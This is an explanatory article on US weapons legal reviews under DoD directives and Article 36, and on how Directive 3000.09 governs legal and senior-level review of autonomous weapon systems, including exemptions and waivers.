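# US military legal reviews of weapons and their application to autonomous systems

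## What is a weapons legal review, and why does the United States carry one out?

A weapons legal review is a government lawyer's written opinion on whether a weapon is lawful under the law of war and any other rules that bind the state. The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, consists of the treaties and customs that govern conduct in armed conflict. In the United States, Department of Defense lawyers write these opinions before the armed forces acquire a weapon or issue it to units for operational use. (The Department has also used the name Department of War since September 2025, including in some of its newer documents.) Most reviews concern familiar weapons such as ammunition and missiles, but the current arguments are mostly about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

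In a weapons legal review, lawyers assess whether a weapon is lawful in itself, not whether a particular attack with it is lawful. A rifle is a lawful weapon, but a soldier who shoots a prisoner with it commits a war crime, which no review of the rifle could have prevented. A shell filled with nerve agent is unlawful no matter who fires it or how carefully they aim, because the United States has joined a treaty that bans chemical weapons. Weapons reviews are meant to identify unlawful weapons like this shell, while other lawyers, under other rules, deal with how soldiers use weapons. The Department of Defense (2017) explained in answers to a questionnaire from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute that its policy is to give commanders at every level legal advisers for planning and conducting operations.

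In practice the line is a little blurred, since very few weapons are unlawful in every conceivable use. Two Army officers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, describe how a review usually proceeds in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*. If the attorneys find no outright bar, they consider the concept of employment (how, where and against what the military means to use the weapon) and any legal restrictions on its use. They may then recommend particular training or rules of engagement, so the opinion can come with conditions. But it is still a general opinion, given long before anyone knows what the target will be.

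### What Article 36 requires

The best-known rule on the subject is Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions of 1949. A state that has joined the Protocol must determine whether using a new weapon would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other rule of international law that applies to that state. The duty arises when the state studies, develops, acquires or adopts the weapon, so a single check just before purchase may come too late. The article covers any new "means or method of warfare", including new ways of fighting as well as new hardware.

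Article 36 leaves each state to decide who conducts the review, what procedure they follow, and whether anyone outside the government sees the result.

More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so Article 36 does not bind the United States as a treaty. US reviews also have a narrower formal scope. In its 2017 answers, the Department of Defense acknowledged that its policy does not specifically require reviews of new methods of warfare. Lawyers advise on them "where appropriate", and an attorney reviewing a weapon would often look at any new method that came with it. That is probably enough when a new tactic arrives with a new weapon, but less clearly so when a unit finds a new way to use a weapon it already has.

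### The American rule since 1974

American military lawyers gave legal opinions on weapons long before they were required to. During the First World War, the office of the Judge Advocate General, the Army's senior military lawyer, advised that newly designed armor-piercing ammunition was lawful. A 1920 Army history, which the Department of Defense quotes, adds that pilots were still reluctant to use it because they feared what the Germans would do to them if they were captured.

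The standing requirement dates from October 16, 1974, when the Pentagon issued DoD Instruction 5500.15, *Review of Legality of Weapons Under International Law*. It required that everything the Department did in acquiring weapons, "and their intended use in armed conflict", be consistent with American treaty obligations, customary international law and the laws of war. The American rule predates Article 36 of Additional Protocol I by more than two and a half years. The diplomatic conference that drafted the protocol opened in Geneva in 1974 but did not adopt the text until June 1977.

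The Department's general law of war program also began in 1974. *Directive 2311.01 on the Law of War Program (U.S. Dept. Defense)* (VanLandingham, 2022) describes it as an immediate reaction to the atrocities that American troops had committed in Vietnam, such as the My Lai massacre. The weapons instruction dates from the same year, so it plausibly had the same origin, but the date alone does not prove this.

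The Department cancelled the 1974 instruction in 1991 through a new instruction on acquisition. By 1996, the requirement that weapons be consistent with international law was one paragraph in the Department's general acquisition directive. The 2003 edition of that directive, numbered 5000.01, also assigned the legal review to an authorized attorney. As late as 2017, the Army's 1979 regulation on weapons reviews still cited the cancelled instruction as its authority.

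Two directives carry the duty today. The first is the Department of Defense's *The Defense Acquisition System* (2020), the current edition of Directive 5000.01. The relevant passage is paragraph 1.2.v, which sits between a paragraph on maintaining a professional workforce and one on data transparency. It has two parts:

- The acquisition of weapons and information systems must be consistent with domestic law, and "the resulting systems must comply" with applicable treaties, customary international law and the law of armed conflict.
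- An authorized attorney "must conduct the legal review of the intended acquisition of weapons or weapons systems".

The duty to review applies to an intended purchase, which happens once, while the duty to comply applies to the resulting system, and nothing in the wording suggests that it ends after delivery. The difference hardly matters for a cannon, which will be the same weapon ten years after its review, but it could matter a lot for a weapon that runs on software, because the software can change after the review.

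Directive 2311.01, on the law of war program, partly closes that gap. Its 2006 edition referred readers to the acquisition directive for the rules on weapons reviews. The current edition, from July 2020, requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons, according to the Lieber Institute article. The word "modified" matters a great deal in the debate over autonomous systems because someone has to decide which changes count as modifications.

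Neither directive changed during the upheavals of 2025 and early 2026. In mid-August 2026, the Department of War's official register, *DoW Issuances*, still listed the 2020 editions of both, with one amendment to Directive 5000.01 from July 2022. No newer edition of either appears to have come out since.

### Does international law require a review anyway?

The United States says it reviews weapons as "a matter of policy." The Department of Defense used that phrase in the first sentence of its 2017 answers and repeated the point several times. Whether the law also requires these reviews is disputed, and there are two arguments that a non-party has a legal duty to review its weapons.

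One possible source of a duty to review weapons is customary international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. A customary rule forms only where states generally follow a practice and do so because they believe the law requires it. McKee and Colclough, at the Lieber Institute, report that lawyers do not generally regard Article 36 as custom. The United States has reviewed weapons for half a century, but it continues to describe the reviews as policy, so its practice does little to show that it believes the law requires them.

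The other argument, which seems stronger, does not rely on Article 36. Every state is bound not to use unlawful weapons. States have also undertaken to respect the law of war, to ensure respect for it, and to instruct their forces in it. McKee and Colclough argue that these commitments together imply a responsibility to assess new weapons, since a government that never examines the weapons it buys cannot reliably keep them. The International Committee of the Red Cross made much the same argument in its 2006 guide to weapons reviews, applying it to all states, whether or not they are parties to the Protocol.

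A duty to avoid unlawful weapons is not a duty to follow a particular procedure for avoiding them. A state could in principle avoid them by other means, such as relying on the legal advisers who work with commanders. Even if the law implies some kind of check, it is hard to show that it requires a written opinion by an authorized attorney before acquisition. McKee and Colclough seem to accept that the implied duty is limited, because they also write that American practice has gone "well beyond what is legally required".

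The Department of Defense's position is closer to the implied-duty argument than its references to policy suggest. In 2017 it described the reviews it conducted before 1974 as part of its efforts to implement the country's international obligations. This explains the purpose of the reviews without conceding that the law requires them. But having described reviews as a way to meet its legal obligations, the government would have some difficulty explaining how it could meet them without reviews.

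### What the Department can change on its own

If the American position is right and the duty to review weapons rests on policy alone, the Department of War can narrow, reassign or abolish the review without a vote in Congress. Its *DoW Issuances Program* (2026) sets out the internal process for drafting, coordinating, approving and publishing the Department's directives. A deputy secretary approved the current edition of Directive 5000.01.

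Rewriting the review policy would not change the underlying prohibitions. A nerve agent shell would still be illegal if no lawyer reviewed it. But without the review, the United States would lose the assurance that someone had checked a weapon's legality before a unit received it.

This worry is reasonable because the surrounding policy is changing quickly. In November 2025, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued several memorandums on procurement. One of them, according to the Department of War's *Secretary of War Announces Acquisition Reform*, transforms the Defense Acquisition System into a "Warfighting Acquisition System". The old name is the title of Directive 5000.01, so the department will presumably rewrite that directive to match, and the sentence on legal review could be changed or removed in the process.

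On June 5, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The Secretary must also review the directive every year after that.

A memo is enough to make smaller changes to legal procedure. In *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, Vincent (2026) reported on a five-page memorandum of November 5, 2026 about weapons for shooting down drones. Under an earlier version, the military was to send completed legal reviews to the Pentagon's General Counsel through a particular deputy. The corrected version routes them through the legal adviser of a counter-drone task force instead, and drops a line about coordinating a "fielding review" with that deputy. Vincent does not specify what kind of legal review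 the memo covers, and defending bases inside the United States raises many questions of domestic law, so the change may have little to do with the law of war. Hegseth also wrote in the memo that "self-imposed restrictions" would not delay protection against drones, and those restrictions would include the duty to review weapons if the American legal position is correct.

Congress could decide the matter by statute instead of leaving it to the Department, and the Senate Armed Services Committee has tried to do so. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defense bill, finished by the committee in June 2026, that would write the review process of Directive 3000.09 into law. The competing House draft would only require the Pentagon to update the directive, leaving most of the detail to the Pentagon, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the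 Senate language would survive. Even if it passed, its provisions concern autonomous weapons and military AI, so the general duty to review every weapon would apparently remain a matter of policy.

### Legal review, senior-level review, and test and evaluation

People often use "weapons review" to mean something other than the lawyer's opinion. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) separates three processes that the word "review" covers. A hypothetical drone can illustrate the differences. It flies over an area, looks for signals from enemy air defense radars, and attacks a radar when it finds one, without an operator approving the target.

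In test and evaluation, engineers fly the drone on a range and measure how often it finds the radar, how often it misses, and how often it mistakes a civilian airport's radar for a military one. The Department of Defense's acquisition directive requires testing to determine whether a system is effective, suitable, survivable and safe for its intended use. That list does not include lawfulness, so an unlawful weapon, such as a nerve agent shell, could still perform well in testing.

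In the legal review, a lawyer uses those measurements to judge whether the drone could be used lawfully. If the drone cannot distinguish an airport from an air defense battery, the lawyer may conclude that it is unlawful, or that it is lawful only where there are no airports. Every new weapon needs this legal opinion, whether or not it is autonomous.

The senior-level review is a policy decision by top Pentagon officials, and only certain autonomous weapons need it. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current text of Directive 3000.09 as of mid-August 2026, requires the review before formal development and again before fielding. The directive's stated aims include reducing the chance of failures that lead to unintended engagements. The department called the review "additional" when it announced the directive. The officials can reject a drone that the lawyers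 have cleared if they think it is too risky or badly supervised, but their approval cannot make an unlawful drone lawful.

Wood and Hamilton point out that all three draw on the same evidence, so thin test data weakens both the lawyer's opinion and the officials' decision. They also find that the time pressure is greatest on the senior-level review. Complaints that "weapons reviews" are slowing down autonomous systems may therefore have little to do with the lawyers.

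## Who conducts the review, and what does the lawyer ask?

The Department of Defense has no central office that reviews weapons. Its policy calls for review by an authorized attorney but leaves most of the procedure to the Army, the Navy and the Air Force, each of which has written its own rules. In its 2017 answers to a questionnaire, the Department declined to use the questionnaire's term "review mechanism" because it did not think it had a single one. The services' lawyers ask much the same legal questions. The services differ more on what counts as a weapon and which changes to a weapon call for a new legal opinion. Both issues matter a good deal for weapons that run on software.

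### A weapon's path through the Army

If the Army wants the radar-hunting drone from the earlier example, it follows the review procedure in Army Regulation 27-53. The current edition, the U.S. Army's *Legal Review of Weapons and Weapon Systems* (2019), replaced a forty-year-old version. It covers development, procurement and fielding, including "off-the-shelf" purchases and rapid fielding, so the Army must review the drone even if it is a finished commercial product or a unit needs it quickly. Non-lethal weapons and cyber weapons also need a review.

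The materiel developer, the Army's term for the organization responsible for acquiring the weapon, requests the review. Under the 1979 edition, the developer sent the Judge Advocate General a general description of the weapon, its mission and its "desired terminal ballistic effects", meaning what the bullet or warhead should do on impact. The developer could submit tests and laboratory studies as evidence. If that was not enough, the Judge Advocate General could ask for more from the developer, the Army's research and acquisition staff, or the Surgeon General, the Army's senior medical officer. Lawyers need medical evidence because one of the legal questions is about wounds, and a technical drawing doesn't show what a fragment will do to a body. The 2019 edition has its own submission procedure, which presumably requires at least as much information.

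The Judge Advocate General is formally responsible for the opinion, but the National Security Law Division in that officer's headquarters writes it. McKee and Colclough write in their Lieber Institute article that the Judge Advocate General can also designate other offices to review specific systems.

In the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons*, Michael Meier, a senior civilian adviser to the Army's Judge Advocate General, writes that the Army should generally review a new weapon twice. The initial review comes at the earliest possible stage, before full-scale development, and the final one comes before the Army awards the first production contract. Lawyers and developers may also talk informally in between, though Meier says this does not happen in every program. He notes that the regulation strictly requires only one review before fielding.

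Two reviews make sense because the lawyer has the most influence early in development, before much is known about how the weapon performs. At that stage, the developer can still change the drone's sensor cheaply, but there is little test data to show that it needs changing. By the time of the production contract, there should be plenty of data, but the Army has already spent most of the development money and is unlikely to welcome bad news.

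According to McKee and Colclough, an Army opinion becomes invalid if soldiers modify a fielded weapon in a way that substantially changes its intended use or anticipated effects, and the National Security Law Division must then review the weapon again. A longer-lasting battery for the drone would not meet that test, but a much larger warhead almost certainly would. A software update that lets the drone recognize another type of radar is harder to classify. The explosion would be the same, but the drone would attack radars it previously would not have attacked, which looks like a change in intended use.

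### How the Air Force and the Navy differ

The Air Force's rules are in Instruction 51-401, *The Law of War* (U.S. Air Force, 2018). The procedure for the Department of the Navy, which includes the Marine Corps, is in an enclosure to its acquisition instruction, SECNAVINST 5000.2G (Department of the Navy, 2022). A standards catalogue lists the Army's 2019 regulation as active, and the Air Force's publications site carries the 2018 instruction. It is less certain that the Navy's April 2022 text is still the latest. All three predate the November 2025 acquisition overhaul, so the services may well have to rewrite them.

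| | Army | Air Force | Navy and Marine Corps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | National Security Law Division, or another office that the Judge Advocate General designates | Operations and International Law Directorate, under the Judge Advocate General | National Security Law office ("Code 10"), under the Judge Advocate General |
| What counts as a weapon | Weapons and weapon systems, including non-lethal and cyber weapons | Devices designed to kill, injure, disable or do damage, but not aircraft or other launch platforms | Anything intended to injure, damage, destroy or disable, with the components it needs to operate |
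| What calls for a new opinion | A change that substantially alters intended use or effects | A modification, or a use that earlier reviews did not reasonably contemplate | A change that adds, alters or enhances harmful effects |
| Timing | Before full-scale development, then before the first production contract | At the earliest possible stage, before acquisition | Consultation before the development contract, then formal review before the first production contract |

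The timing differs less than it may appear to in the table. The Air Force allows for rare cases in which circumstances prevent an early review, but a lawyer must still finish the review before anyone uses the weapon in an operation. Similarly, the Navy requires a formal review before fielding or use for weapons that arrive outside a normal acquisition program. For weapons in the Air Force's special access programs, which have extra secrecy, a deputy general counsel conducts the review under a fairly flexible deadline, no later than when the weapon's "potential becomes manifest".

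The Navy is the most specific about what the lawyer must receive. The command requesting a review sends a plain-language memorandum with a list of all the weapon's parts, a description of how it works, and the number of people needed to operate it. The memorandum must also cover the concept of employment, the weapon's accuracy, its effects on the human body and on objects, and any test data. The Air Force's list is shorter, but it includes an item that is useful for a weapon like the drone. The request must describe "the intended guidance process", or how the weapon finds its way to a target.

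#### Modified weapons

The Air Force's rule exempts minor modifications of cyber capabilities from a new legal opinion, such as software changes that don't alter the intended effects, but it has no such exemption for weapons. Read literally, it apparently requires a new opinion for even a small patch to a missile's software, which is odd. Air Force lawyers probably don't review every patch, and they may not regard the smallest ones as modifications.

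The Navy counts a change to a weapon as a modification if it "adds, changes, or enhances" the weapon's injuring, damaging, destroying or disabling effects, whether on the target or on people and objects nearby. A Navy program manager could argue that the software update for recognizing another type of radar is not a modification, because the drone's warhead does the same damage as before. A Navy lawyer could answer that the update changes what the drone damages, and that this is also a change in effects. The lawyer's reading seems better to me in substance, but the definition's wording does not settle the question.

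#### Aircraft, cyber tools and targeting software

The U.S. Air Force's *Legal Reviews of Weapons and Cyber Capabilities* (2011), Instruction 51-402, revised the service's definition of a weapon and began requiring legal reviews of cyber capabilities meant for use in cyberspace operations. It excluded software whose only purpose is to get into an enemy's computer and collect data, and it included a sample form for requesting a review. The 2018 instruction that replaced it kept the reviews of cyber capabilities but specified that these capabilities are not weapons. The Army's regulation, by contrast, treats some cyber tools as weapons.

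Both Air Force instructions exclude launch platforms, so a lawyer reviews the bomb but not the aircraft that drops it. This works well when a pilot chooses the target, but less well when the aircraft's own sensors and computers do, because the bomb may be ordinary and the legal risk lies in the aircraft. The Navy's definition also excludes ships and aircraft, but its rules count a platform as a component of the weapon to the extent that the weapon relies on the platform's sensors or processors to identify targets and trigger release.

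Software that only advises a human falls outside the review. Meier gives three examples from Army demonstrations in 2020 and 2021. TITAN, a ground station, turns data from satellites and other sensors into targeting data; Prometheus uses an algorithm to help identify targets in that data; and FIRESTORM matches those targets to available weapons. In the 2020 demonstration, they cut the time between detecting a threat and choosing a weapon from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Meier concludes that none of them needs a weapons review, because a commander still decides whether to attack. The Navy's rule on platforms would probably not change that conclusion, since none of the three triggers the release of a weapon. But a commander who has seconds to consider a recommendation depends heavily on the software behind it, and Meier asks whether the United States should extend legal reviews to such systems.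 He thinks doing so might be unworkable or too burdensome.

### The three legal questions

The lawyer's questions come from the Department of Defense's Law of War Manual, first published in 2015. A weapon fails if the law specifically prohibits its class, if its intended use is "calculated to cause superfluous injury", or if it is inherently indiscriminate. Air Force lawyers look for a specific prohibition first and continue only if they find none, which is sensible because a ban on the whole class is enough to reject the weapon.

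The lawyer asks whether a treaty binding the United States or a rule of customary international law specifically prohibits the weapon in all circumstances. The Department of Defense gives blinding lasers as an example. A 1995 protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness to unenhanced vision. The ban depends on design, so it does not cover a laser rangefinder merely because it could injure someone's eyes. Air Force lawyers must also check for prohibitions in domestic law.

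**Unnecessary suffering.** Any effective weapon causes suffering, so the lawyer must compare the injury with the military purpose. Under the Navy's instruction, which gives the clearest test, a weapon fails if it "invariably" causes unnecessary suffering, or harm out of proportion to the military advantage its users can reasonably expect. This test is hard to fail. A weapon can cause terrible wounds and still pass if there is a good military reason for the feature that causes them.

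**Inherently indiscriminate.** A weapon is inherently indiscriminate if its users cannot direct it at a military target or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The Navy asks whether users can control the weapon well enough to direct it against a lawful target. The test applies to the weapon itself, so misusing an accurate rifle does not make the rifle inherently indiscriminate.

The Army's First World War opinion on armor-piercing ammunition is an easy example to work through. The published history records only the conclusion, that the ammunition was lawful, but an argument for it is easy to reconstruct using the three modern questions. Treaties of the period dealt with bullets that explode or expand in the body, and an armor-piercing bullet does not need to do either. Its hard core has the obvious military purpose of getting through metal, and there is no clear reason why it would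 wound a person much worse than an ordinary bullet. A pilot can also aim it as well as any other ammunition.

The radar-hunting drone is a harder case. No treaty prohibits weapons for being autonomous, and the drone's warhead presumably injures people in the same way as other warheads of its size, so the review depends on whether the drone is inherently indiscriminate. Suppose that in 100 test attacks it hits 97 military radars and three radars of the kind found at civilian airports. As far as their published contents show, none of the three services' rules gives an acceptable error rate. The lawyer therefore has to judge whether three mistakes in 100 mean that users cannot direct the drone at military targets, or only that they have to be careful about where they launch it.

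The Navy offers some help with this judgment by requiring the command to compare the new weapon's accuracy with that of similar weapons that have already had a legal review. If an older radar-hunting missile passed with five mistakes in 100, there is a strong case for approving the drone. This comparison makes opinions more consistent, but it helps least when a weapon is the first of its kind, and it carries forward any error in the earlier opinion. The Air Force similarly lets its lawyers consider, and even incorporate, a legal review by another service or a foreign military, although that review does not bind them.

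### Lawful, but with restrictions

A weapon that passes all three questions may still be subject to rules on its use. The Law of War Manual tells the reviewer to look for legal restrictions specific to that type of weapon. Mines are the standard example, because the law permits some but regulates their use to protect civilians. If there are any restrictions, the lawyer compares them with the concept of employment. A plan to scatter mines along a road that civilians use could fail at this stage even though the mine itself had passed.

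The lawyer may also recommend practical measures. For example, if the opinion clears the drone only for areas without civilian airports, the lawyer might suggest that operators check a map of airports before each launch.

The Department of Defense explained in 2017 that the reviewing attorney, acting alone, generally cannot attach conditions or restrictions to a weapon's use. The commander and the operator must obey the law of war in any case, but a recommendation that goes beyond the law, such as the airport map, has no force until someone with command authority turns it into an order.

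The lawyer probably has the most influence through the description of the weapon's use. An opinion that clears the drone for open desert does not clear it for a city. If an Air Force unit later wants to use it near a city, that use was arguably not reasonably contemplated in the earlier review, and the instruction calls for a new review. The Army's test of a substantial change in intended use could lead to the same result. The Navy defines a modification only as a change to the weapon itself, so a new use for an unchanged drone does not clearly require a new opinion.

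The services also differ on how far the lawyer should go into questions of use. A Navy review must specify any legal restrictions. In 2011 the Air Force put legal issues about employment "beyond the scope" of the review, leaving them to the unit that uses the weapon. Under the 2018 instruction, reviewers still need not address these issues, but may note them if they could affect a decision to invest in the weapon. For example, a weapon that is lawful only in the desert may be a poor purchase for a service that expects to fight in cities, and it is cheaper to learn this before signing the contract.

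### The 2026 counter-drone memoranda

Two recent memoranda from Secretary Hegseth add a step after the legal review of weapons that shoot down or disable drones. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) describes the first, dated September 28. That memorandum mainly addressed causes of delay other than legal review, such as permission to use radio frequencies and long safety reviews, and it told the officials responsible for reviews and approvals to treat delay as an operational risk. It also made Joint Interagency Task Force 401, the Pentagon's counter-drone organization, a repository for technical data and hazard assessments used in weapon safety reviews. Lawyers need much of the same data, so the repository could help them too if they have access to it.

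Under the corrected version of November 5, completed legal reviews go to the General Counsel through the task force's legal adviser. That version deleted references to a deputy general counsel responsible for a group of unmanned-systems programs. A footnote identifies the deletions, but the Pentagon did not explain the change to Vincent.

The memorandum does not appear to change who writes the reviews, because they are already complete when they reach the adviser. A 2013 directive had already made the General Counsel responsible for guiding and coordinating significant legal issues in weapons reviews. The new routing should give the General Counsel a fuller view of counter-drone reviews across the services, which might help catch inconsistent opinions.

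Time pressure may matter more than the routing. Under the corrected memorandum, senior officials must record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone equipment as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. Vincent does not say whether this applies to a delay caused by a legal review. If it does, officials will have to record the risk of waiting when a lawyer holds up an opinion to ask for more test data. Vincent mentions no similar requirement to record the risk of going ahead without the data.

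## How are autonomous weapons reviewed under Directive 3000.09?

Autonomous weapons need the same legal opinion as every other weapon, and Directive 3000.09 determines which ones also need a senior-level review. The Department of Defense issued the directive in November 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The 2023 edition still appears to be in force, although the White House ordered an update that was due in early September 2026.

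### What the directive covers

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, not by how sophisticated the software is. Operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems select their own targets, but an operator can stop them before they do unacceptable damage. Semi-autonomous weapon systems engage only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

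A semi-autonomous weapon may still find and track possible targets, point them out to the operator, choose when to fire, and steer itself onto the target. Even a missile that finds its target after launch can count as semi-autonomous, provided the crew fires it in a way that makes the seeker likely to detect only the chosen target when it switches on. That is much easier on an empty sea than in a crowded strait, so a weapon's classification can depend partly on tactics.

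A particular formation of enemy tanks is a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank is not. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a case between the two. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a tank formation that its reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the drones arrive. The definition does not settle whether drones that then search the area for individual tanks are still attacking the group the commander selected.

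The directive does not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator guides manually, mines, unexploded ordnance, or systems that are not weapons. Mines also go off without further human action, but the law has separate rules for them. These exclusions do not remove the ordinary legal review, so a new mine still needs one under the general acquisition rules.

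The exclusion for non-weapons is harder to apply to software that plans attacks across many weapons. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes treating the whole chain from detection to attack as a weapon system. That would extend review to much of the targeting software that is now exempt, but it would also require deciding where such a system begins and ends.

### The senior-level review

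Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. The Under Secretary of Defense for Policy and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The third official is the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering for development and the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment for fielding. Formal development begins at "Milestone B", the decision to start full engineering work, in the largest programs and after the preliminary design review in others.

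Before development, the officials mostly review a design and plans. They verify, among other things, that the weapon will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intends, and that it will stop or request more input from the operator if it can't. They also check that the design and the concept of employment account for risks to people and objects that are not targets.

Before the military fields the weapon, the three officials need results from tests in realistic conditions, including an enemy trying to interfere. The tests must also show that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon if it doesn't work as intended. Operators must have suitable training, and someone must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's use or surroundings that could make it fail. The Department of Defense set no maximum failure rate. The directive's glossary calls for reducing unintended engagements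 to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, so the three officials must decide what is acceptable.

Four kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior-level review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which the military intends them to work autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend a base with people in it, or a crewed ship, vehicle or aircraft, against sudden or massed attacks, provided that they select only materiel (equipment) as targets;
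- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again only against materiel;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, such as some forms of electronic jamming.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles is new in the 2023 edition. Under the 2012 edition, supervised defensive weapons were exempt only if they did not select humans as targets. The current limit to materiel targets looks similar, although a crewed attack boat presumably counts as materiel.

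An approved weapon also needs a new senior-level review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the old approval no longer fits. Program managers who are unsure whether their weapon needs approval can ask a working group of officials from across the Pentagon, including the General Counsel's office.

It is unclear how often the Pentagon has used this process. Breaking Defense (2023) cited a spokesperson's 2019 statement that no weapon had yet needed the senior-level review. Either no proposed weapon had fallen outside the exemptions in seven years, or any that did had received a waiver. In September 2023 a Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

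### Legal review in the two editions, and the waiver

Legal review appears in five places in the 2012 edition, counting the waiver clause. The 2023 edition has counterparts to all five, with important differences in wording.

| | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Before formal development | Preliminary legal review complete (Enclosure 3, 1.a(5)) | The same (4.1.c(7)) |
| Before fielding | Legal review complete (Enclosure 3, 1.b(6)) | The same (4.1.d(7)) |
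| Duty of the services and agencies | Ensure legal reviews of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons (Enclosure 4, 8.b) | Ensure legal reviews of their acquisition, procurement or modification (2.9.c) |
| General Counsel | Guides and coordinates legal reviews of weapons submitted for senior approval (Enclosure 4, 5) | Guides and coordinates significant legal issues in autonomy, and coordinates on the legality of submitted weapons (2.6) |
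| Waiver for urgent need | Expressly leaves out legal review (Enclosure 3, 2) | Does not mention legal review (4.2) |

The two deadlines in the first rows apply only to weapons that go through the senior-level review. A service must complete both opinions in coordination with the General Counsel, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, but a Navy lawyer, for example, would write the opinion on a Navy weapon. Neither edition defines "preliminary". The lawyer writing the preliminary opinion would presumably have the design, the concept of employment and the test plans, but few test results.

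The services' duty is broader because it covers every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon within the directive, including the exempt ones. The 2023 directive added the word "modification" and says legal reviews "must address" consistency with domestic and international law, which is firmer than the "should ensure" in the 2012 text.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior-level review in urgent cases. The directive's 2012 edition allowed this "with the exception of the requirement for a legal review", so an autonomous weapon fielded under the waiver still needed a lawyer's opinion.

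The 2023 edition drops those words. In cases of "urgent military need", the Deputy Secretary may now waive "the requirements in this section and Paragraph 1.2.c". That section, Section 4, contains both legal-review deadlines, and paragraph 1.2.c requires senior approval. Read alone, the clause seems to let the Deputy Secretary waive the legal review too.

But the waiver does not cover Section 2, which contains the services' own duty to conduct legal reviews. Directives 5000.01 and 2311.01 also require the review, and a waiver under Directive 3000.09 does not suspend them. The better reading is therefore that a service still cannot acquire or field the weapon without a legal review. The drafters may have dropped the old exception because they thought it redundant.

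The change could still have practical effects. A waiver removes the senior officials' duty to verify that the lawyers have finished their review. It could also remove the separate preliminary opinion before formal development, at least where service rules require only one review. The General Counsel's role might also shrink, because the directive has that office help check the legality of weapons "submitted" for senior approval, and a weapon with a waiver might never be submitted. These effects would occur in an emergency, when a second review of a hurried opinion would be most useful.

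Requesting a waiver has also become easier. The 2012 edition listed the three approving officials with an "and", so apparently all three had to make the request. Since 2023, any one of four officials can make it. Congress now requires notice of each waiver.

### Three weapons, and the reviews each must pass

The radar-hunting drone from the earlier sections is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. Israel's Harpy has hunted radars this way since the early 1990s, according to Just Security. The other two weapons are a gun that automatically shoots at missiles approaching a crewed warship while a sailor watches and can stop it, and a guided missile that a soldier locks onto a specific tank before firing.

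| Weapon | Class | Test and evaluation | Legal review | Senior-level review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar-hunting drone | Autonomous | Yes | Yes | Yes, before formal development and before fielding |
| Ship-defense gun | Operator-supervised autonomous | Yes | Yes | No, while it stays within the defensive exemption |
| Guided missile | Semi-autonomous | Yes | Yes | No |

The drone needs the senior-level review because it searches for targets. Although it attacks only materiel, it is not exempt, because the exemptions for lethal autonomous weapons cover only defensive uses supervised by an operator. A service must have a preliminary legal opinion on the drone before formal development and a completed one before fielding, unless the Deputy Secretary grants a waiver.

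The gun also selects and fires at targets by itself, and may well do so faster than the drone. It is exempt because its job is to protect a crewed ship from incoming weapons when there is little time to react. The exemption would not cover using the same gun to attack anything that moved along a coast. Combatant commanders, who run American operations in each region, may not use a weapon in that way without specific approval.

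The missile's ability to steer itself does not change its class, because the soldier has already chosen the tank. If the manufacturer added a mode in which the missile flew to a valley and attacked any tank of a certain model, that mode would be autonomous, because a model of tank is not a specific target group. The missile would then need the senior-level review even if soldiers rarely used the mode.

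Whether a weapon needs senior-level review depends on how the military intends to use it as well as on what the hardware can do. Anduril's Altius drones, described in Just Security, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision to attack. With that restriction the drones work as semi-autonomous weapons, so a service could plausibly field them without the review. Skipping the review is reasonable if the restriction is built firmly into the system. If the restriction is only a rule in the operating manual, a unit under pressure could drop it fairly easily, although the directive forbids that without approval.

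### How the legal questions apply to autonomy

Lawyers usually ask three questions when reviewing a weapon, and the most important for autonomy is whether the weapon is inherently indiscriminate. The other two are whether a specific rule prohibits the weapon and whether it is designed to cause unnecessary suffering. These matter less because the Law of War Manual takes the position that no rule prohibits autonomy as such, and the wounds a weapon causes usually depend on its warhead.

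The American answer to the third question relies on the Manual's view that the rules on conducting attacks impose duties on people. A drone cannot have an obligation, so the law does not require it to judge whether a radar is a military objective or whether the harm to civilians would be excessive. The person who uses the drone has to make those judgments. American delegations have made the same argument at the UN talks on autonomous weapons. The directive is consistent with it, since it requires "persons" who authorize, direct or operate the weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war.

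The reviewing lawyer therefore needs to show only that a commander who knows how the drone behaves could direct it at lawful targets and keep its effects within the law. The lawyer does not have to show that the drone itself can apply the law of war, which no existing weapon does in the way a trained officer can.

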